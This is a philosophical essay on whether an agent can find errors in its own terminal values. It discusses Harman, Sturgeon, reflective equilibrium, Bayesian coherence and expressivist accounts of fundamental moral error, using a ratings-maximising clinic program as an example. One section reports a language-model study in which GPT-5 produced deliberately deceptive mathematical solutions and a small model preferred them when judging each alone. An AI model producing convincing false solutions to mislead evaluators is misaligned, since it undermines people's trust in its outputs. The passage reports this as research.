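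Gilbert Harman illustrated the difficulty in *The Nature of Morality* (1977). A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." Someone else turns a corner, sees children setting fire to a cat, and sees that it is wrong. Neither has to reason to their conclusion, but a good explanation of the physicist's observation includes the proton, while we can explain the other person's reaction by what the children did and how she came to have her moral views, without adding that the act really was wrong. Harman concluded that her reaction is not evidence of a moral fact in the way that the trail is evidence of a proton.

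Nicholas Sturgeon replied in "Moral Explanations" (1985) that moral facts often explain things. Hitler's depravity helps explain what he did, which helps explain why people think he was depraved. If he hadn't been depraved, he would have acted differently and people would have judged him differently. Likewise, if the children had been doing nothing wrong, they would not have been torturing a cat, and the passer-by would not have been appalled. Sturgeon thinks Harman can deny this only by setting our moral beliefs aside from the start, and a physicist who set physics aside would have no reason to believe in protons either.

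I think this is a fair reply to Harman, because it applies the same rule to ethics and physics. But it does little to help find a mistaken value, because people with terrible values can say the same thing. A passer-by who thinks cruelty to animals doesn't matter would see the children and judge that they were doing nothing wrong. By her standards, if they had been doing something wrong, such as burning down a neighbour's fence, she would have noticed.

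### Reactions that come as a surprise

In *Practical Induction* (1997), Elijah Millgram argues that people learn what matters from experience, much as they learn facts. Pleasure and displeasure act as observations, and we generalise from them. An agent that meets unfamiliar situations needs to learn what is worth wanting in them, because the desires it started with can't cover everything.

Suppose a doctor has wanted for years to run a hospital, for the sake of the position itself. She gets the job and is disappointed. She didn't choose this reaction, any more than an astronomer chooses whether a star appears. On Millgram's view, her disappointment is evidence that the position was not worth wanting for its own sake. If later honours disappoint her just as much, she has some evidence that the same is true of status in general.

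A follower of Hume could reply that the doctor wanted satisfaction all along and was wrong about how to get it, which would be an ordinary mistake about means. This is surely true of some people, but less convincing as a claim about everyone. The doctor may never have thought about how the job would feel, and might have taken it even if someone had warned her that she wouldn't enjoy it. It would be hard to tell from her behaviour which description is correct, since under both she takes the job, is disappointed and stops caring about status.

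Reactions can also mislead. A medical student who feels horror at her first dissection has not discovered that dissection is wrong. A nurse who felt horror in her first week on a badly run ward may feel nothing after ten years, even though the ward has not improved. So far, values and beliefs are in the same position. To learn from reactions, people need some view about which ones are signs of what matters, just as the two clinic programs needed assumptions about what a bad trial result means.

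The clinic program is not in that position. Suppose a human administrator who has come to care only about ratings walks through the dementia ward and finds a woman crying in wet sheets. The ratings don't reflect any of this, but he is horrified and begins to wonder whether they are all that counts. The program receives the same information in a nurse's report. If it had forecast a quiet night, it may be surprised in one sense, and it will correct the forecast. But it has no reaction to the woman's distress that could conflict with its utility function. It might predict the administrator's horror quite accurately and use the prediction only to estimate whether he will complain.

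The program's designers could make its score drop whenever a report mentions crying. This would give the program a second value and might well improve its budgets, but it would not give the program evidence that its first value was wrong. To do that, the designers would also have to make the program treat some signals as reasons to doubt its utility function.

### A difference of kind or of degree?

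A belief about the world has little content if it doesn't change what its holder expects. If the second clinic program believes the back-pain treatment works, it should expect patients who receive it to get better.

This is why bad standards of evidence tend to make an agent fail by its own values. The second program, now 99% sure of the treatment, buys it for the whole clinic. The patients' backs still hurt, and they say so in the survey. The program could treat this failure as a good sign too, but it would then waste more money next year. That waste is bad by its own utility function, and would be just as bad by one that also counted the suffering of patients who can't report it. So an agent usually has a reason to repair standards that lead to false forecasts, whatever it values. A mistaken terminal value doesn't produce false forecasts. The first program expects its budget to raise the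 ratings, and the ratings go up.

Some factual beliefs, however, can be as impossible to correct as values. This happens when the holder rules out the truth in advance, as the agents who were certain of a coin's bias did, or when the belief is about something nobody can observe, as in a carefully invented story about a distant star.

For an agent with a single fixed utility function, factual beliefs and values still differ in kind. Its standards of evidence may be as circular as its values, but failed forecasts can give it a reason to repair those standards, though never a reason to doubt its utility function.

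For people, I think the difference is large but still one of degree. They have reactions they did not choose, which sometimes go against their values, and they can learn from these. But people's reactions vary more than their observations of rain do, and may have been shaped by the same values they are supposed to test. Trusting a wrong reaction is also less likely to cause trouble later than trusting a wrong observation. If a nurse misreads a dose, the patient's condition may soon show it, but if she slowly stops caring about patients who can't complain, she may still have a long and contented career.

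## How much error can an agent find by making its values consistent?

An agent with only one value has nothing to compare it with. Most people have many values, as well as opinions about many particular cases, so they can look for conflicts and revise whatever causes them. Philosophers call the goal of this process reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's general principles and her judgements about cases agree after she has adjusted each in light of the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, this process is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Since a person can carry it out alone, it is a good test of how much error an agent can find using only its own values and judgements.

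### From logic to justice

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the procedure as it applies to logic in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He asked what justifies a rule of inference, such as the rule that takes us from "all nurses work nights" and "Ann is a nurse" to "Ann works nights". He answered that a good rule fits the particular inferences we accept, and a good inference fits the rules we accept. We change a rule if it permits an inference we can't accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. Goodman admitted that this was circular but thought the circle was virtuous.

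John Rawls applied the procedure to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and named it "reflective equilibrium". He starts from "considered judgements", which a person makes without hesitation when she is calm, well informed and has nothing to gain from the answer. She then looks for principles that would account for these judgements. If a principle conflicts with a judgement, she can revise either one. Rawls treats even firm convictions, such as the belief that religious intolerance is unjust, as only "provisional fixed points".

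How much error an agent can find this way depends on how wide a range of views she considers. Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium from the late 1970s, distinguished narrow from wide equilibrium. In a narrow equilibrium, a person's principles match her initial judgements, apart from a few irregularities she has smoothed out. To reach a wide equilibrium, she must also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories of psychology, economics and what a person is. These may persuade her to abandon judgements that were already consistent with one another.

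Daniels adds that the background theories must have some support of their own. Suppose an administrator wants to maximise patients' survey ratings and defends this policy with the theory that welfare is just reported satisfaction. If he believes the theory only because he already values only ratings, it gives the policy no extra support.

### The administrator reflects twice

Suppose this administrator, who cares only about ratings, examines his principle that money should go wherever it raises reported satisfaction most. He writes down that it was right to hire a second receptionist and improve the meals, and wrong to buy a sign that nobody noticed. All of these judgements fit the principle. But he was once a nurse, and he still thinks it is wrong to leave an unconscious patient in one position until he gets bedsores. The principle implies that turning the man in the coma wastes staff time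 unless it raises somebody else's rating.

If he wanted only a narrow equilibrium, he might treat the judgement about bedsores as an irregularity and drop it. Instead, he looks more widely and considers the rival principle that money should go wherever it does patients the most good. This fits his judgements about the receptionist, the meals and the sign just as well, since ratings usually rise when patients are better off. It also fits his judgement about bedsores. He remembers that he first became interested in ratings because he thought they showed how patients were doing. He adopts the rival principle and so finds his error.

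Now suppose everything else is the same, but he has spent his whole career in offices and has no such judgement about unconscious patients. He considers the rival principle and sees that it would move money to the man in the coma, but he has no opinion about the man that supports it. He reads a medical textbook and learns how bedsores develop and how painful they can be. None of his beliefs connect unreported pain with how he should spend money, so the textbook doesn't conflict with his principle either. He reaches equilibrium with his mistake intact, even though he has been just as careful as the former nurse.

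Most real people have other judgements that could conflict with a mistaken value. Even this administrator would probably be angry if a hospital neglected his own mother while she was under sedation. If he also thinks that similar cases deserve similar treatment, the conflict returns. The clinic program has no such reaction, because its only judgements about cases are those that follow from its utility function. Reflection can find an error in a value only if the agent already holds some part of a better value.

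That part may be faint. If the former nurse feels only slight unease about the man in the coma, Rawls's rule of setting aside hesitant judgements would exclude the one judgement that could have corrected him. Carl Knight rejects the rule in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* (2006). He imagines someone who hesitantly accepts all ten judgements that follow from one principle, and confidently accepts just one of the ten that follow from another. The rule would favour the second principle, although the first fits far more of what the person thinks. Knight would include every judgement and let the person weigh them.

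### What reflection catches and what it misses

The administrator could find at least three sorts of mistake in this way:

- **Contradictions.** He may say that all patients count equally and also that patients who can't fill in the survey count for nothing.
- **Principles with unacceptable results.** Maximising ratings would justify sedating a habitual complainer on survey day. If he can't accept that, he has to change the principle.
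- **Values that rest on false beliefs.** He may ignore unresponsive patients because he thinks that none of them is aware of anything. In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues asked a woman whom doctors had diagnosed as vegetative to imagine playing tennis, and her brain responded much as healthy volunteers' brains did. If lack of awareness was his reason, he now has to reconsider.

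A wider search can also correct a mistake that a person makes consistently. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett objected in 1980 that the method would justify the gambler's fallacy, the belief that red is "due" after a run of black at roulette, because some people reason this way so regularly that a rule permitting it would fit their judgements. Beisbart and Brun reply in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (2024) that probability theory is a relevant background theory, and that anyone with good reason to accept it also has good reason to reject the fallacy. This is a fair answer for gamblers, but a theory that would correct someone's mistaken values is harder to find, because a scientific theory conflicts with a terminal value only if the person already accepts a moral claim linking the two.

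Reflection fails to catch an error when the principles and the judgements share it. It can also make the agent's values worse. If the former nurse has fifty judgements that fit the ratings principle and one correct judgement that doesn't, he may restore consistency by giving up the correct one.

Reflection may fail to correct even the mistakes it should catch. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that professional philosophers gave different answers to moral puzzles depending on the order in which they read them, and that neither expertise nor time to reflect reduced the effect. A philosopher can try to compensate, for example by reading the puzzles in a different order, but only after learning from the study that she has the problem.

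### Coherent and abhorrent

Allan Gibbard, an American philosopher, imagined an "ideally coherent Caligula" whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. This Caligula has no false beliefs and knows exactly what his victims feel. His plans all serve his aim, and he has no sympathy or sense of fairness that could conflict with it. Further reflection would make him a more efficient torturer but would not change his aim.

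Sharon Street's "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) discusses several such "ideally coherent eccentrics". One of them, whom Derek Parfit invented, cares about his future pain in the usual way except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Street thinks that what people have reason to do depends on their own attitudes, so she accepts that a perfectly coherent eccentric would be making no mistake. She argues that this sounds absurd mainly because we picture an ordinary person with one strange preference, which would conflict with many of that person's other values. She thinks a fully coherent Caligula would be more like a visitor from another planet.

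Street's point about psychology gives some reason for optimism about people. A cruel man usually loves someone, resents cruelty to himself, or needs excuses for what he does, and any of these can reveal a conflict in his values when he reflects on them. This reason for optimism doesn't extend to agents without a human upbringing or human feelings.

Whether Caligula is in error depends on what counts as a value error. If a value is mistaken only when its holder would reject it after ideal reflection, and ideal reflection means reaching equilibrium, he has made no mistake. A moral realist can say that his value is false and that he will never find out. His victims can also say, correctly, that he has given them no reason to accept what he does to them.

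Rawls once called the method of reflective equilibrium "a kind of psychology" that does not presuppose objective moral truths. In *The Methodological Irrelevance of Reflective Equilibrium* (2015), McPherson criticizes it on these grounds, arguing that a method for describing our moral sensibilities doesn't explain how we could have moral knowledge. Elijah Millgram, in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium* (2014), also doubts that the method can achieve what its defenders expect.

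### Unreasonable starting points

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath built an argument from cases like these in "Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?" (2010). They imagine someone who believes that morality sometimes requires killing people at random. He is calm and confident, knows the relevant facts, and has nothing to gain. His belief qualifies as a considered judgement because Rawls's conditions restrict how a person forms a judgement, not its content. The man then follows the procedure correctly and arrives at principles that require random killing.

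Kelly and McGrath conclude that following the procedure flawlessly is not enough to make moral beliefs reasonable. We could add a rule that the procedure may start only from reasonable judgements. But then separating good values from bad ones would depend mostly on what makes a starting judgement reasonable, which the procedure does not explain.

Defenders of the method usually refuse to add the rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, filtering judgements in advance would require moral standards, which defenders think we should settle on only after considering all the arguments. T. M. Scanlon replies instead that we can admit the man searched conscientiously without agreeing that his conclusions have any justification. Scanlon says we should ask where the man's reasoning diverged from ours and who made the better decision at that point. This is sensible advice for us,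 but the man would answer the same question using his own judgements, just as we would use ours.

Richard Brandt had made a more general objection in 1979. He wrote that a firm moral conviction has a status "no better than fiction", and that making fictions coherent doesn't make them true. Knight replies that reflective belief is weak evidence, but better than none. One of his reasons is that we can't rule out the theory that reflective belief itself makes moral claims true. Another is that if moral truth is independent of us, clearing away errors and bias probably brings us closer to it.

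The first of these reasons supports Caligula's values as much as anyone else's. Suppose there is a 10% chance that reflective belief makes a moral claim true, and that the claim otherwise has an even chance of being true. Someone who believes it on reflection should then be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55% confident. Caligula can make the same calculation about the value of suffering. Knight's second reason is better, but it assumes that a person's judgements contain some truth that the errors obscure.

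Knight also asks much more of a person than consistency. She must find out what other people think, try to explain why they disagree with her, and seek experiences that make up for gaps in her own. A white middle-class man, for instance, might watch a film about the lives of black working-class women. These steps would expose many prejudices that a search for contradictions would miss. Knight accepts that some prejudices could survive even the fullest reflection. He thinks little can be done about these, and that every other method in ethics has the same limit.

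Beisbart and Brun accept part of Brandt's objection. They agree that coherence can raise a judgement's credibility but can't create it from nothing, and they call it "epistemic alchemy" to expect good results no matter where one starts. On their view, a successful equilibrium must include some judgements that are credible for reasons other than their fit with the rest. They think it plausible that a normal person's sense of which judgements are credible is reasonably accurate, and that anyone who isn't a sceptic about justification has to assume something similar.

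This assumption seems reasonable for people in general. It is less useful to a person who wants to know whether she is an exception, since the random killer also finds his own judgements credible.

### When agreement is evidence

Bayes' rule shows why coherence needs something to start from. Suppose a moral claim has an even chance of being true, and that a person makes three judgements that all support it. Each is twice as likely to occur if the claim is true as if it is false. If the three are independent, in the sense that once we know whether the claim is true, one judgement tells us nothing more about the others, then each doubles the odds:

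1 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, or 8 to 1 in favour.

If three independent judgements each double the odds that a claim is true, its probability rises from 1/2 to 8/9. If all three have a single cause, such as one lesson at school, the second and third add no evidence, because the lesson that produced the first was bound to produce them too. The odds are then only 2 to 1, and the probability is 2/3. If the judgements have no initial credibility, meaning that they are just as likely to occur whether the claim is true or false, each multiplies the odds by 1, and the probability stays at 1/2 however many judgements agree.

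Judgements can also come from sources that tend to mislead. If a claim starts at a probability of 1/2, and each of three independent judgements supporting it is twice as likely to occur when the claim is false, the probability falls to 1/9. A person who wrongly believes each judgement is twice as likely when the claim is true will put it at 8/9, and her values will look as coherent to her as they would if she were right.

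The philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the classic illustration in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946). Several unreliable witnesses who have not spoken to one another tell the same detailed story. We wouldn't believe any one of them alone, but their agreement can make the story very probable, because they would be unlikely to all make the same mistake.

Agreement between independent witnesses can be strong evidence even when each witness is unreliable. Suppose a car could have any of 100 equally likely number plates, and each witness names the right one only 10% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. A plate named by one witness has a 10% chance of being right. If two witnesses independently name the same plate, the chance rises to about 55%, and with three it is about 93%. Moral questions often have far fewer possible answers. When the only options are "right" and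 "wrong", two unreliable people will often agree by chance.

Lewis's example doesn't show that more coherence always means more truth. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of reports is also the more probable, even if the witnesses are independent and equally reliable and the two sets started out equally probable. Erik Olsson proved a similar result in *Against Coherence* (2005) and concluded that coherence is not a reliable sign of truth. Bovens and Hartmann concluded, more mildly, that we can rank some pairs of sets by their coherence but not others.

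When a person reaches reflective equilibrium by adjusting her judgements until they fit together, their agreement also becomes weaker evidence, like the agreement of witnesses who compare their stories before a trial. She would learn more from how well her judgements agreed before she changed any of them, particularly if she had formed them at different times and for different reasons. She also cannot build up the kind of support that Knight draws from doubt about the nature of morality by adding more judgements. If the chance that reflective belief makes claims true is 10%, ten further judgements that support the same claim leave her 55% confident in it, because they all depend on that one possibility.

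### A computer model of reflection

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the procedure into a computer model. They represent a topic as a fixed list of sentences with fixed logical relations between them. The agent's commitments are the sentences she accepts, and her theory is a consistent set of principles from the same list. Her position gets the score

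Z = a × account + s × systematicity + f × faithfulness,

where the weights a, s and f add up to 1. Account measures how closely the implications of her theory match her commitments. Systematicity is higher when fewer principles imply more sentences. Faithfulness is lower when she has denied or dropped commitments that she started with.

The agent chooses the theory that scores best with her present commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and so on. This process always stops, according to DebateLab@KIT's *computational philosophy projects*, a page from Gregor Betz's research group. She is in full equilibrium if no other position scores higher and her theory implies all of her commitments and nothing else. Beisbart and colleagues ran simulations with simple examples and concluded that the process can improve an agent's commitments, as defenders of the method had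 hoped.

The formula also makes it easy to see how reflection could remove a correct judgement. Suppose that the former nurse has narrowed his options to two positions, with these invented scores:

| | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the ratings principle and drop the judgement about bedsores | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Keep the judgement and add a principle about patients who can't answer | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |

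If the weights are 0.4 for account, 0.4 for systematicity and 0.2 for faithfulness, dropping the judgement scores 0.92 and keeping it scores 0.88. If he swaps the last two weights, keeping it scores 0.94 and dropping it scores 0.90. He finds his error only if he gives enough weight to his original commitments relative to the simplicity of his theory. A high weight on faithfulness would not be a good rule for everyone, because it would also help the random killer keep his belief. The formula does not compare the agent's commitments with the truth.

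Different agents can also reach different reflective equilibria. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modeled a community in which every agent is certain to reach an equilibrium of her own. They found it surprisingly difficult to get the community to converge on a small number of equilibria, even when they restricted how the agents deliberated. If two of these equilibria contradict each other and there is a single moral truth, at least one of them contains a mistake that its holder's reflection did not remove.

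### Coherence in language models

Some language models answer questions more accurately after learning from their own answers, even though nobody tells them which answers are right. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains this as a search for coherent answers and compares its end point with reflective equilibrium. The paper shows that several existing methods, including debate between copies of a model, carry out this search exactly or approximately.

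They define the coherence of a set of answers as

χ = Σ log₂ P(answer n | answers 1 to n − 1),

where P is the probability that the original model gives to each answer once it has seen the earlier ones. The sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole set, so it is never above zero, and more coherent sets come closer to zero. In one of the paper's examples, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. Mustard is the more popular choice for burgers and ketchup for chips, at 35% each, but only 17.5% of people choose that combination. Mayonnaise on both has a coherence of about −1.74, and mustard with ketchup has −2.51. The most coherent pair therefore contains neither of the most popular sauces. To find coherent answers to a long list of questions, the model picks a question at random, answers it again in the light of all its other answers, and repeats.

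The definition assumes that the order of the questions makes no difference, which is only roughly true of language models. The link with accuracy depends on a more important assumption about the original model. Suppose that someone supplies the correct answers to N randomly chosen questions, and we choose the set of answers that best combines agreement with these and coherence. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

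accuracy ≥ 1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N), where G = −2χ* + log₂ e.

Here χ* is the coherence of the true answers according to the original model. If N is 10,000, δ is 0.05 and G is 1,000, the formula guarantees an accuracy of at least 55%. If the model assigns the true answers a much lower probability, so that G is 5,000, the formula gives no guarantee.

Qiu and colleagues' main theorem is that, among methods that favour sets of answers with short descriptions, the best worst-case guarantee comes from the starting model that most closely matches the process that generates the true answers. They point out that the method with the best guarantee may not give the best results in practice. They offer only a conjecture about why models improve when they maximise coherence without any correct answers to check against.

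Their experiments gave encouraging results on mathematics:

- GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to groups of about five related problems, and also solutions that were deliberately wrong but convincing. A very small model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it judged them one at a time. When the researchers measured how much the solutions in a group supported one another, the same small model favoured the honest ones.
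- A language model with one billion parameters answered 100 school mathematics problems over 40 rounds. In the best setting, its average accuracy rose from about 25% to 36% over 100 runs, and the best round of each run averaged 46%. On problems that were not part of the process, accuracy rose from roughly 30% to 40%.

In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, twelve scientific questions and four emotional ones, such as how to cope with losing a job. Over 2,048 rounds, its scientific answers took on the style of its emotional ones. By the end, it was describing photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers say they chose the set-up in which the effect was clearest. The answers had become more alike, which is a kind of coherence, but the original answers would have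 been more useful to a student who wanted to know how plants use light.

To correct a model's values with the same approach, Qiu and colleagues suggest starting from a model that already has good values. Deception and other bad behaviour would be hard for that model to predict, so they would lower the coherence of its answers. This could work well against occasional mistakes. If most of a model's answers treat patients who can't speak as mattering, but a few answers about budgets leave them out, those few will fit badly with the rest. The approach would not help if the starting model had the wrong values. Qiu and colleagues accept that the process can settle on answers that are coherent but false, and that even a small flaw in the starting model's values could have arbitrarily large effects.

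Qiu and colleagues are more hopeful about moral progress in general. They argue that mistaken ideologies nearly always turn out to conflict with new observations, and their example is the conflict between slavery and the idea of universal human rights. The appeal to consistency was a powerful argument against slaveholders who declared that all men are created equal. But universal rights are a moral idea, not an observation, so a slaveholder who had never accepted the idea could reject it without contradicting himself.

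The accuracy theorem is also hard to apply to values in practice because it requires a supply of correct answers. Mathematicians can check the answer to a sum, but people who disagree about whether an unconscious patient's pain matters will also disagree about which answers to supply. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, proposes that developers follow the philosophers' method more closely. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model uses written principles to criticise and revise its own answers. Brophy objects that the principles stay fixed, and would let developers revise them when they conflict with considered judgements about cases. This can correct a bad principle only if someone in the process has a judgement that conflicts with it. If a model had learned only from administrators who care about nothing but ratings, leaving the man in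 the coma unturned would be entirely consistent with its values.

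## Can I coherently think that my own deepest values are wrong?

A person who has reached reflective equilibrium may know that reflection leaves some mistakes in place, and suspect that she still has one. This suspicion seems sensible, even admirable, but it is hard to say what it could mean if moral judgements are more like desires than beliefs, as one influential view holds.

### Expressivism and quasi-realism

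The view is called expressivism. The philosopher Sebastian Köhler describes it as the claim that we should explain what sentences mean by the judgements people use them to express, combined with the claim that judgements about what is right or good direct action, whereas ordinary descriptive judgements, such as that it is raining, represent the world. A. J. Ayer held an early version. He thought that to call stealing wrong is to express disapproval of it, and he concluded that moral sentences are neither true nor false.

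Simon Blackburn thought that ordinary moral talk needed no revision. In 1984 he began a project he called quasi-realism, which aims to show that an expressivist can sincerely say everything a realist says about right and wrong. Bex-Priestley (2018), in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, describes the usual first steps. Judging it true that stealing is wrong is just judging that stealing is wrong, so "It's true that stealing is wrong" expresses the same disapproval. Someone who says that torture is wrong whatever anyone thinks of it expresses disapproval of torture in all circumstances, including those where people like it.

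Doubt is harder for expressivists to explain. In *Fallibility for Expressivists*, Beddor imagines a student, Ava, who has written a term paper arguing that it is wrong to eat meat. She is confident, but she adds that she might be mistaken, because she knows that ethics is difficult and that many clever people disagree with her. If her belief were about grass, she would mean that it might not describe the grass accurately. But expressivists take her moral belief to be a kind of disapproval, which isn't supposed to describe anything, so they need another account of what she means by "mistaken".

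Blackburn gave his answer in *Ruling Passions* (1998). He admires information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence, and he sees that other people form bad opinions because they lack these qualities. He thinks it would be "unpardonably smug" to exempt himself. So when Ava worries that she is mistaken, she is worrying that she would change her mind if she had more of the qualities she admires. Blackburn compares searching for such mistakes to standing on one part of Neurath's boat and inspecting the others.

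### Egan's objection

Andy Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007), argued that Blackburn's account works for many moral mistakes but fails for one kind. Egan calls a belief stable if its holder would keep it through any change she would endorse as an improvement. A fundamental error is a stable belief that is mistaken. It need not be about anything important. Lenman (2014), in *Gibbardian Humility*, gives the example of someone who thinks it is wrong to open a boiled egg at the big end and would not be persuaded otherwise by any new fact or gain in sensitivity. Conversely, if Ava were wrong about something as basic as whether pain matters but could still correct herself, her error would not be fundamental.

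The objection, applied to Ava, goes like this:

1. Other people can be fundamentally mistaken. The ideally coherent Caligula, who approves of torture and would go on approving of it after any change he welcomed, is an example.
2. On Blackburn's account, a belief of Ava's is mistaken only if some improvement would lead her to abandon it.
3. If the belief is stable, no improvement would.
4. So none of Ava's beliefs can be both stable and mistaken.
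5. She can work this out without examining any of her beliefs, so she has an advance guarantee against fundamental error.
6. She can't extend this guarantee to anyone else. To judge that Caligula is mistaken, she only has to disapprove of torture, and she can do that without supposing that he would ever come to agree.

The asymmetry is troubling partly because it is the exemption that Blackburn called smug. Ridge (2015) also points out, in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, that anyone else who accepts quasi-realism will infer that they have the same guarantee. If Caligula accepted it, he would conclude that his own stable beliefs were true. Since he and Ava disagree about torture, they can't both be right. The guarantee is then no better as evidence than a utility function's high rating by its own standard, which a wicked function would also receive.

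### What is an improvement, and what looks like one

Blackburn (2009), in *Truth and a Priori Possibility*, replied that Egan had confused two claims. The first is that a belief is true if no change its holder could recognise as an improvement would undermine it. The second is that a belief is true if no improvement would undermine it, whether or not the holder could recognise it as one. Blackburn accepts the second but rejects the first, which Egan's argument needs.

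The distinction makes sense when Ava thinks about other people. Suppose she knows a nurse who has come to admire toughness and would regard any loss of sympathy as progress. Ava can say that the nurse would be better for some changes the nurse would never welcome. She can say the same of herself at twelve. It is less clear what she would be thinking if she said it about herself now.

Köhler pressed this point in 2015. As Bex-Priestley explains his argument, when Ava judges that Caligula may be stably mistaken, she thinks that his view would survive every change he would endorse but might not survive the changes she approves of. These thoughts are consistent because the changes are different. When she tries to think the same about herself, the two sets of changes are the same, so she would have to believe both that her view will survive them and that it might not.

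Blackburn also says that replacing a false belief with the truth is always an available improvement, so no false belief could survive every improvement. Beddor objects that this makes the account circular. Blackburn set out to explain what it is to worry about a moral mistake, and he now explains it as worrying about changes that include correcting moral mistakes.

### "Would" and "could"

Whether a belief is stable depends on whose standards decide what counts as an improvement, because Ava's standards may change along the way. Suppose that she takes a course in clear thinking, which makes her more detached. Once detached, she decides that it would be better still to stop feeling sympathy for animals, and she then gives up her belief about meat. Ridge distinguishes three ways to understand stability, and they treat this case differently:

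- **From now.** Only changes that Ava would regard as improvements by her present standards count. Today she would be appalled at losing her sympathy, so the episode does not make her belief unstable.
- **Endgame.** Each change must look like an improvement from the end of the series. The episode counts if the detached Ava approves of both changes, but not if she has come to regret the course.
- **Each stage.** Each change must look like an improvement when it happens. The episode counts, because she approved of each change at the time.

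Ridge prefers the third reading because a person has no rational way to abandon a belief that is stable in this sense. An awkward consequence is that an unstable belief may still be correct, since a person can lose a good value through a series of steps that each seemed like progress. The tough nurse may have lost her sympathy this way.

Ridge then argues that the thought Köhler found contradictory is consistent. Ava can believe that a pen would fall if someone dropped it and still allow that it might not, because she hasn't completely ruled out, say, a fairy who keeps it in the air. In the same way, she can believe that her view would survive every improvement while allowing that it might not. Ridge gives the example of his own belief that pleasure is sometimes good as an end. He may be unable to imagine any evidence against it, but he accepts that this could be a failure of his imagination.

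There would still be a contradiction if Ava were completely certain that her belief would survive. Ridge thinks nobody should be that certain. He can't completely rule out even the theory that nothing is good, because several very clever colleagues have defended it. He says that anyone who is certain that no improvement could change her mind is already smug, whether or not she is an expressivist.

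This explains how Ava can be modest, but it doesn't seem to meet Egan's challenge. On Ridge's account, Ava doubts whether her belief is really stable. Egan's challenge was to make sense of the thought that her belief is stable and she is wrong anyway.

### The end of inquiry

Bex-Priestley shows why an expressivist of Blackburn's kind can't coherently think that her own deepest values are wrong. He imagines a great hall of possible people, arranged by how well informed and how sensitive they are. Suppose Ava's ideal is Irene. Irene may be dissatisfied with herself and admire Jon, who admires Karen, and the path may end with Edna, who would change nothing about herself. When Ava doubts her view about meat, she approves of this path and thinks that Edna may disagree with her. If Ava's view is stable, everyone on the path agrees with her, including Edna, so nobody is left whose disagreement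 could make sense of the thought that she is wrong.

Bex-Priestley concludes that such an expressivist has to accept this conditional: "Necessarily, if my judgement J is stable, then it is true." Ava has to accept it even if she has no idea which of her judgements are stable, so Ridge's advice not to be too certain doesn't help her. Ridge had considered a similar argument, in which Ava imagines becoming certain of one of her beliefs. He answered that, by her actual standards, she would find this imaginary self dogmatic. But in Bex-Priestley's case, Ava's belief may already be stable without her knowing it, so she doesn't have to imagine becoming anyone else.

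Bex-Priestley sees three ways for an expressivist to respond. She could hope that everyone's path leads to Edna, so that nobody is fundamentally mistaken. She could say that Caligula's judgements are correct in his own terms and just different from hers. Or she could accept the asymmetry. Bex-Priestley accepts it, because he can't bring himself to think that Caligula speaks the truth about torture.

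He argues that this is less arrogant than it sounds. He can still doubt every one of his moral judgements, and he thinks many people are much better at ethics than he is. He also believes that the people he has met can correct their mistakes just as he can, though he knows this only from experience. The only thing he can't believe is that his own false judgements are beyond correction. He regards this as an advantage over realism, because expressivists don't have to answer a sceptic who suggests that they are completely cut off from moral truth.

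But Caligula could dismiss the sceptic in the same way. Bex-Priestley replies that he has access to moral truth because he has the qualities of a fairly decent inquirer, which Caligula lacks, and not because he is himself. Caligula would have a different list of the qualities of a decent inquirer, and he would score well on it. The argument may entitle an expressivist to stop worrying about fundamental error, but it would do so equally if her values were terrible.

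### Is the remaining asymmetry smug?

Lenman tries to show that the asymmetry is harmless by asking what is wrong with smugness. He treats smugness as a vice of people who disagree but have to live together. The opposite vice is having no confidence in one's convictions, and the virtue lies between the two. He thinks the main rule is reciprocity, so Ava shouldn't demand more openness from a meat-eater than she is willing to show in return. An expressivist can follow this rule as well as anyone. Lenman adds that by talking to each other, people normally presuppose that their disagreement is not fundamental. He thinks this presupposition is usually right, because even deep disagreements arise against a background of massive agreement.

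Lenman also imagines the Others, clever creatures in a remote galaxy whose moral beliefs are alien and perhaps horrible. No argument could bring them and us to agree. Asked whether the Others are wrong, he answers, "Not really, they are just very different." He follows Allan Gibbard, an expressivist who thinks that morality needs only a modest kind of objectivity, enough for people to work out together how to live. Lenman therefore thinks we should worry about being isolated from one another rather than from moral truth.

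Blackburn's rule is good for arguments between neighbours, and following it would help people find many ordinary mistakes. But his answer about the Others depends on their being far away. If Caligula lived in the next street, his neighbours would have to stop him, and they would surely say that he was wrong and not just different. They would then be accusing him of a kind of error that, on Blackburn's account, none of them can make.

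Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons suggested in 2015 that quasi-realists should explain ordinary doubts but reject the claim that a person might be wrong even after every improvement. They see this as a claim about what morality is rather than a moral claim, and they say an expressivist can deny it because it is part of realism.

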